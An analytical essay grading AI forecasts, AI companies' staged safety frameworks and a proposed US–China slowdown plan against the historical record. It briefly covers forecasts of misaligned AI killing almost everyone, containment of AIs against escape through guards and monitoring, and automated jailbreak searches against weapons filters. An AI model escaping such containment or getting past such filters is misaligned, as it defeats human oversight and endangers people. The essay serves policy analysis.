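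OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the AI researcher planned for 2028 as a system that can deliver larger research projects on its own. The AI intern was supposed to noticeably speed up the company's human researchers. Neither description includes a test or a passing score. A human intern might run experiments that someone else designed or might produce a publishable result, and an AI system could do the first long before the second.

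September 2026 has passed, and whether OpenAI met its goal depends on which kind of intern it meant. If AI helps OpenAI's staff about as much as METR thinks it helps Anthropic's, OpenAI has easily met the weaker version, a noticeable speed-up. Judging the stronger version requires different evidence, such as a record of which projects the system completed, how much help it needed and how often it failed. Without such a record, outsiders would learn little from an OpenAI announcement that it had met the goal, much as they learned little about the first Soviet five-year plan from the official figure of 93.7%.

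The next milestone, a system that can carry out a whole project alone, should be easier to judge because there would be no human contribution to subtract. Judging it would still require outside access of the kind METR had at Anthropic, preferably with fewer redactions. AI 2027 now forecasts an earlier date than OpenAI's March 2028, so if that forecast is right, OpenAI will beat its own schedule.

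### Fast scenarios after fast years

Rapid progress makes every fast scenario look good. Suppose ten people each published a scenario in 2021, spread evenly from very slow to very fast, and none had special insight. After five years of fast progress, the two who predicted the fastest progress would look remarkably perceptive, and readers would remember them. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is subject to this selection effect, since hardly anyone would be grading it today if AI had stalled.

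Some earlier forecasts of rapid AI progress failed. The AI Futures Project mentions the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A list of bold AI forecasts that starts in 2021 omits such cases.

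AI 2027 is a better test than the 2021 essay because it was famous from the day it appeared, so people chose to track it before they knew the result. Its pace of 65 to 90% is therefore free of the selection that makes the 2021 essay look more accurate. However, AI 2027 became famous partly because of that essay, and it attracted far more attention than slower scenarios did, so no equally detailed slow forecast is available for comparison.

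The authors also assigned most of the grades. They were hard on themselves in some respects, publishing a spreadsheet of every prediction, acknowledging the error in their graph and choosing 65% as the headline when another average would have given 84%. But they also decided which measures to keep, used their own estimates for some outcomes and judged whether each piece of narrative "seems correct". An outside grader working from the April 2025 text, with the scoring rules fixed in advance, might get a somewhat different figure, and the grading would take little effort relative to the attention these forecasts receive.

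### What nobody can grade yet

The scenarios have passed or nearly passed tests on the years before the events they are famous for.

| Claim | Scenario or roadmap | Due |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the leading American model | AI 2027 | Early 2027 |
| AI takes over all coding at the leading company | AI 2027 | March 2027 |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | Situational Awareness | End of 2027 |
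| Superintelligence | AI 2027 | Early 2028 |
| The US government runs an AGI project | Situational Awareness | 2027 or 2028 |
| True automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 |
| AI has automated most of the economy | AI 2027 | About 2029 |
| A trillion-dollar computing cluster | Situational Awareness | 2030 |
| Misaligned AI kills almost everyone | AI 2027, racing ending | 2030 |

Success so far is weaker evidence for these claims than a pace near 1 might suggest. Most of the predictions for 2025 and 2026 extended existing trends in spending, revenue and benchmark scores, while the later ones depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Introducing a study of forecasts about this loop, METR (2025) noted that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI can do AI research, while sceptics expect nothing so dramatic. The pace multiplier can't settle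 that disagreement, because it stretches the scenario's whole timeline by one factor and assumes that the loop exists.

METR's finding is the first substantial evidence about the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it strong evidence for an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. That acceleration depends on whether AI can keep improving itself fast enough without more computing power. A company whose researchers all work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same number of chips to finish the same experiments.

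The claim in the last row of the table applies only if the AI is misaligned, the companies notice warning signs and they decide to keep racing. If they stop, that ending will remain untested. The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the group published them partly to bring one about. The group's later scenario, AI 2040, describes such a slowdown. If governments or companies adopt one, the forecasts for 2027 will remain untested too.

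## What happened to staged AI safety frameworks

Several AI companies have written staged safety frameworks, which set out when they would restrict their own work. The frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do instead of to a date, so the companies don't have to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, but they still have to predict whether anyone will recognise it, whether the safeguards will be ready and what their rivals will do. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and has logged changes to it since, so it is the easiest to check.

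### The forecasts inside the design

A framework starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The company tests its models against the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the company has to apply stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

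Anthropic called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

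The design works only if several forecasts come true. Tests have to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and engineers have to finish the safeguards before it does. Anthropic also expected other companies to copy the policy, and hoped that governments would step in by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company. Anyone who relied on the policy was also predicting that Anthropic would keep its promise when doing so became difficult. None of these forecasts had a date or a probability, but Anthropic reviewed most of them when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

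### The first two and a half years

The first problems were small. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists how it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. The policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power became dangerous. In one field, the tests were not designed to provide that margin, and Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence.

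Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. In response, it tightened its procedures and relaxed the rule to allow six months between tests instead of three. The missing margin is more serious than the three-day delay, which hardly matters. A threshold gives little protection if the company can't tell how close its next model will come to it.

The forecast about building safeguards did much better. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy. ASL-3's main protection against misuse is a set of AI filters, called classifiers, that check requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the costs were reasonable and that the policy pushed it to build better filters than it otherwise would have.

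However, Anthropic eased the security standard in the same month. The ASL-3 standard already did not require protection against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but changing a target late makes meeting it less informative, as it did with Soviet plans. ASL-3 is good evidence that the company could build strong safeguards on time, but weaker evidence that it could meet its original standard.

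The least accurate forecast was that tests would show when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models began passing most of the tests that the company could run quickly. It could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing a quick test doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, the company also has more powerful models than the one tested.

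Anthropic applied the safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. That is a sensible rule for one company, but it undermined another purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to announce that a model had reached a dangerous level and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and an announcement that it couldn't rule this out is much less persuasive.

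Governments acted, but more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. By February 2026, laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice had started to require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic complained that safety had gained no meaningful traction in the federal government. This changed somewhat during the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to the company's own decision to let independent evaluators work inside it.

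### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to hold models back. It divided the old requirements into measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this division and explains that the company can't commit to the stricter measures on its own. Anthropic (2026) still listed Version 3.4 as current on December 2.

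In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports explain what the company's models can do and what protects against misuse. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company might find the higher safeguards impossible. As an example of the last problem, it cited a report by the think tank RAND on protecting model weights. According to the report, the highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

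In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, an Anthropic insider expects the change to upset people. The insider points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A close reading of the text would have shown that the promise was conditional.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, and that Anthropic broke them. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow, and that the company is more transparent because of the roadmap and Risk Reports. But both documents still rely largely on Anthropic's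 own account, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty it cited in 2026, having said in 2023 that it expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company. Two weeks before rewriting its policy, it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold, which concerned AI research. Crossing it would not necessarily have forced a pause, because the policy mainly required a written case that the risks from misaligned models were under control, and Anthropic was already publishing similar reports. But the company withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it, so nobody knows whether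 it would have kept the promise.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic correctly predicted that its rivals would copy the basic design of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. In April 2025 the company dropped the two lowest grades and removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked. Under the new version, a model graded high needed adequate safeguards before release. If a model was graded critical,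 OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level.

OpenAI rewrote the framework again in 2026. That year it gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that its own tests supported the rating. This agreement looks like a success for measurement. Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons because a model can attack a realistic computer network in a laboratory without hurting anyone. The rating has not kept GPT-6.2 Astra off the market. Under the 2023 rule, the most severe grade would stop a model only if the grade still applied after safeguards, and OpenAI has changed the rules twice since then.

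Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets a lower alert threshold for each, to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. An alert lets the company start work on safeguards while it is still unsure whether a model has reached the critical level. The first framework set a goal of full implementation by early 2025, which Google expected to be well before the risks appeared.

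All three companies have allowed for what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 version let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google wrote in its February 2025 update that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and Anthropic's current policy has an appendix about competitors. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top" in which one company's caution would spread to the rest, but these clauses can also release companies from their commitments when a competitor is less careful.

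### The AI research threshold

The threshold for AI research is the point at which AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. It is hard to define because progress depends on people, computing power and ideas, and because AI helps with only some of the work.

Anthropic has changed the definition several times. In March 2025 it split one threshold into two. A model would cross the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. In February 2026, version 3.0 instead described AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. This could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement in capabilities.

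Doubling research productivity is much easier than doubling the rate of progress. If, for illustration, progress is proportional to the square root of research effort multiplied by computing power, then doubling effective research effort with AI while computing power stays the same speeds up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Research effort would have to quadruple for progress to double. Anthropic said the April clarification did not significantly change the policy, but for anyone who had read the threshold as a doubling of productivity, it made the threshold much harder to reach.

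Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists another update to this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the current definition, which a company can meet in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

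In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the margin of error on METR's later estimate was far wider than that gap.

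#### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the same passage:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
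- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not from the performance of its current models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, describes the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, because the card covers one model while the filing covers the company's overall progress. But an investor who read only the filing and a customer who read only the card could get opposite impressions. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

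The advantage of basing the decision on expected models is that Anthropic could respond to a danger before fully measuring it. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the company built the tested models, so a company that waits for them will react late.

The determination is a forecast that outsiders can't check, although it concerns perhaps the most important threshold in the policy. Anthropic did not explain in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing material that included forecasts for future models. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to disclose risks early, since investors are more likely to sue over an omitted danger than over one that never materialised.

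The determination did not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its planned response at this threshold includes closer monitoring of its own AI development, ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. Its roadmap includes dates for much of that work.

### Scoring the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's list of dated safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken goals just because it couldn't meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and date of each completed or changed goal, a fuller record for scoring than most of the roadmaps in earlier sections provide. Seven goals have a result so far.

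| Goal | Original date | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 | Met early |
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | Recorded as done on April 2 | Met |
| First phase of a very secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" | Changed |
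| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as done on July 8 | Met, perhaps a week late |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Done | Met |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired on October 19 | Partly missed |
| Automated search for ways past the weapons filters | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 | Met early |

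Anthropic met five of the seven goals by the original date or within about a week of it. That is a much higher rate than most studies of long-range forecasts have found, but these goals were only weeks or months away and the company controlled the work. Some were also easy, such as the first two, which required it to write an internal report and choose some projects.

The automated search is the most impressive success, because Anthropic had described the test in advance. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give forbidden answers, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters, or 24 combinations. The automated system did better on 23 and tied on one, and it took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months. The goal covered chemical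 and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological filters.

The secure research environment was delayed the most. On April 2, Anthropic set a goal of finishing the first phase in about six weeks. It later extended this to about six months, four times as long, because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. The project was supposed to include physical security, but the team mostly left that out. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

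For its alignment goal, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could make useful assessments with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but it reports that this work now features in all its recent system cards. It had high confidence in the rest of the alignment assessments, yet it tested its own safety arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of its training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. Dropping the checks for that reason was reasonable, but retiring the whole goal left the roadmap without any dated alignment goal.

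In the October edition of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considered it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have finished most of its goals by then. Three weeks later it announced that it had met the AI research threshold. Its open goals included the system for monitoring its AI development, due by January 1, 2027, and the main programme of security improvements, due by July. Under the 2023 design, unfinished safeguards were the reason to hold back, but that design defined the threshold differently, so it isn't certain that the old promise would have applied.

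### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its next model anyway. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, will move from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

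Several reports, including Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described this as a delay to the model's release. A delay to training is stricter than a delay to release, because a company can use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and internal use speeds up AI research.

The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule, even when its rivals have not agreed to do the same. It is weaker evidence that the threshold system works, because Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision, and nothing in the policy required it. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could pause voluntarily whenever it saw fit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid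 growing criticism from the AI safety community and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

Amodei also wants a law that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise of its own in February, saying that such a rule was too great a burden for one company alone. His position is consistent with that reason, but the rule now depends on governments, which have so far moved more slowly than Anthropic expected.

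Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The monitoring system is due on January 1, so its completion would be one visible sign of progress. But Anthropic has not announced a test that the safeguards must pass before training begins. If training starts in January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it started because the safeguards were ready or because the six weeks were over.

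## Correcting a staged AI plan by the historical record

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a plan for avoiding the disasters described in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* describes year by year how the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It contains dated stages and quantities, so readers can check it against the record of older roadmaps before most of its dates arrive.

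The authors call the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but they say the effects they describe after the deal are predictions. Most of the plan is therefore a claim about what would happen if the deal were made. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in notes to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe.

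| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, declare their chips and pause training |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centres, under a limit on capability that rises in steps |
| 2032 | The United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion AI chips, counted as Nvidia H100s |
| 2033 | US output starts to grow by more than 80% a year |
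| 2035 | Development pauses when AI matches top human experts |
| 2037 | Lie detection for AI systems becomes reliable |
| 2038 | Alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, becomes a science |
| 2040 | Aligned AIs take over functions such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The deal depends on counting chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors would find an estimated 98.5% of the chips and move them to sites that the other side can audit. At the 2035 pause, companies would put their expert-level AIs to work on alignment. Guards, constant monitoring and slow network connections would keep the AIs from escaping.

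### The plan in six parts

The table matches a main claim of each kind with the historical cases closest to it.

| Part of a roadmap | Claim in Plan A | Closest historical cases | Error found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trend | Superintelligence by 2030 without a deal | Cost and performance trends | Errors in both directions, about five times as large at ten years as at one |
| Speed of adoption | Output grows by over 80% a year | Energy technologies | Solar in 2020 was nearly four times the roadmap's figure; companies finished 7% of green hydrogen on time |
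| Date of invention | Lie detection in 2037 | Nanotechnology, early AI programmes, cellulosic ethanol | Late or still missing |
| Instruction to producers | Declare all chips, cap robots, publish research | Soviet and Chinese plans | Planners revised the targets, and producers hid or invented results |
| Background assumption | The deal lasts from 2029 to 2040 | Policy assumptions in energy and climate scenarios | Policies changed, and smooth paths left out upheavals |
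| Order of stages | Deal, monitoring, growth, pause, alignment, handover | Large projects | 8.5% finished on budget and on time |

The instructions look most reliable where outsiders can count the result, as with China's solar farms. Here the inspectors would work for a rival government, so they would have a strong reason to check carefully. The demand that companies publish all their AI research is much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't count unpublished ideas the way they can count chips.

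The dates for inventions need the largest correction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review on LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time. In Mullins's sample, only about 16% of expert forecasts came true within the margin. The plan can tolerate a missed date, though, because it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

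The plan has output growing 80% a year, or about 60-fold between the start of 2033 and the end of 2039. The reviewer guesses 30 to 60% a year, which would mean 6-fold to 27-fold growth over the same period. Solar capacity grew 29% a year over the past decade, and solar is only one industry. In the plan, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the government supports the rest with a dividend paid out of growth. If AI replaces workers on schedule but growth is slower, the deal could lose public support in the years when it matters most.

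Plan A requires a deal that lasts eleven years. Astral Codex Ten cites two arms control precedents: the START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A deal as long as Plan A's is possible, but two cases are far too few to establish a base rate.

### The 2030 premise after four months

*AI 2040* uses 2030 because a story needs a date. It also says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, and asks governments to act soon because the time remaining is uncertain. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that 2030 was roughly co-author Thomas Larsen's median estimate when the team began writing. By the month of publication, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In November the authors revised their forecast again, and they now expect that in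 2027 AI could replace every human researcher at an AI company.

Superintelligence may come soon after such an AI. On the plan's default path, as quoted in an unofficial *Executive summary*, it arrives only two months after AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away, if AI can keep improving its own software without more chips. On that path, a deal signed in 2029 would come at least a year too late. Even in the original story, governments act "only in the nick of time".

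Much of the plan doesn't depend on the year. Its principles are to buy time, publish research, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible, and the pause begins when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes co-author Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that verification and transparency alone would achieve a lot. Greenblatt's view partly answers the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was the conjunction argument that too many unlikely things had to go right. That argument is weaker against a plan whose parts are useful separately.

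Other parts of the plan are tied to the calendar. The next elected president takes office in January 2029, whatever AI can do by then. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, so work that began in earnest in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and December 2028. If the November forecast is right, even December 2027 may be too late.

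A late deal would also be weaker. The authors calculate that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but that depends on what the project starts with. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A secret project that began with a stolen automated researcher would presumably need much less time.

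The most useful correction to the plan is to act before 2029. By July, Kokotajlo already thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Companies have also begun to act. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September, more than two years before the deal in the plan.

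### How early a trigger has to be

A plan can also use a capability threshold to trigger its safeguards. The threshold has to be below the dangerous level, because testing and building safeguards take time while AI keeps improving.

Suppose a capability doubles every D months, testing takes E months and safeguards take L months. A model reaches the trigger in month 0. The test results arrive in month E, and engineers finish the safeguards in month E + L. By then the capability has doubled (L + E) / D times. For it to be no higher than the dangerous level at that point, the trigger can be no higher than this fraction of the dangerous level:

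2^(−(L + E) / D)

If D is 4, E is 3 and L is 9, the capability doubles three times in the 12 months, so the trigger must be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the danger began with tasks that take a person 160 hours, work on safeguards would have to start when models can do 20-hour tasks.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, D. Halving D squares the fraction, so one-eighth becomes one sixty-fourth, which corresponds to tasks of two and a half hours.

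| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 30% |
| 4.5 months | 2.7 | 16% |
| 4 months | 3 | 12.5% |
| 3.5 months | 3.4 | 9% |
| 2 months | 6 | 1.6% |

In METR's original trend, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. The more recent estimate is 3.5 months, and AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026. A company that set its trigger at 30% based on the original trend would now be far too late. If it set the trigger at one-eighth and the doubling time then fell to two months, models would become dangerous after six months, and the safeguards would take another six. When the safeguards were ready, models would be at eight times the dangerous level.

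L is a planner's estimate, so the record of large projects suggests a further correction. If nine months of work on safeguards took 24% longer than planned, a typical delay for public-sector IT projects, the trigger would fall from one-eighth to about one-twelfth. If the work took almost 70% longer, as in the worst sixth of IT projects, the trigger would fall to about one twenty-fourth.

The same arithmetic applies to Plan A's monitoring equipment. If governments order it only after a model reaches a trigger, L is 12 to 24 months. With three months of testing and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be between about 1/13 and 1/108 of the dangerous level. Building the equipment now would be simpler.

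If a company sets its triggers very early, its own staff may stop taking the repeated alarms seriously. Models at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level will look harmless to almost everyone, and some of the safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary.

#### Capabilities without a scale

The formula needs a quantity that can double, but nobody can say what one-eighth of the ability to help make a biological weapon would be. A company can instead use a substitute such as computing power, as Anthropic did with its sixfold safety margin. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, sixfold growth takes about nine months, less than the 12 months in the example. A substitute also fails if the dangerous ability appears suddenly.

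Without a usable scale, the company can set a start date L + E months before the earliest month in which the ability might plausibly appear. This requires it to forecast when the ability will appear, which triggers were meant to avoid. It can also do what Anthropic did and apply safeguards whenever it can't rule the ability out, though that works only if the safeguards already exist.

AI research is a harder case because the capability shortens its own doubling time. Suppose the first doubling after the trigger takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Four doublings then fit into 12 months, so safeguards that take a year need a trigger at about one-sixteenth of the capability level that requires them. Any number of doublings would take less than 20 months in total. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but under this assumption no trigger is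 early enough for safeguards that take two years.

### Dates against conditions

Plan A puts dates on its stages for the sake of the story. Astral Codex Ten explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the aligned AIs ask for time until 2100, they should get it. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, advised removing all the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates.

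The staged agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on a condition instead. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous AI development immediately but keep existing applications. It would limit the scale of training and restrict research that pushes AI further. Development would resume when it could proceed safely, which might take decades according to MIRI's summary of the agreement. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the proposal's authors work.)

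Limiting research as well as training makes sense, because better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If they make each chip three times as effective every year, then after two years the limit allows models that would have needed nine times the computing power when it was set.

Other proposals would start restrictions only when a condition is met. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would affect development only when models came too close to being able to cause global threats. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce without trusting each other.

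These conditions are all somewhat vague. Under the treaty that halts development only after a warning, companies keep building while people disagree about whether AI is "too close" to dangerous, whereas under the MIRI agreement they stay stopped until people agree that development is safe. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous thresholds makes this difference important. According to the trigger calculation, a treaty that relies on warning signs also has to set them very early, while one that stops development first doesn't depend on detecting the danger in time.

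The drawback of stopping first is that a long halt has to survive politically. Plan A says that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Plan A itself carries a similar risk, because it lets companies keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the extra computing power would make the new race much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. Kokotajlo thinks the racers might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Plan A allows chip production to quadruple each year, and at that rate output would rise a hundredfold in about three years and four months.

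The plan addresses this by putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where they would be easy to destroy. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. If they refuse, Forethought's objection becomes much stronger.

Dates are still better than conditions for work that has to be ready in advance. Chip makers' suppliers needed to know years ahead when the next generation was due, and the companies that build monitoring equipment need a delivery date too. Dates also make delays easy to see, while a plan to act "when necessary" can be put off for years without missing a deadline. But a date is a poor reason to lift a restriction. If the two governments resumed training in 2031 because that was the date in the plan, their decision would not depend on the state of alignment research.

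### Whether old error rates apply to AI

One good reason to distrust all these corrections is that the historical cases are few. The five invention programmes mostly missed their main dates, but even if 45% of such programmes succeeded on time, five in a row would miss about one time in 20.

AI may also differ in kind from technologies such as solar panels, because AI can help design better AI. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years. If so, the record of late inventions is little help in predicting lie detection in 2037. That argument depends on the AIs doing the research already being trustworthy, which is a large part of what they are supposed to achieve. It also applies much less to the political stages, because negotiators and voters still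 think at human speed, as Kokotajlo points out about social change in general. The record of treaties and government projects therefore probably applies better to those stages than to the research.

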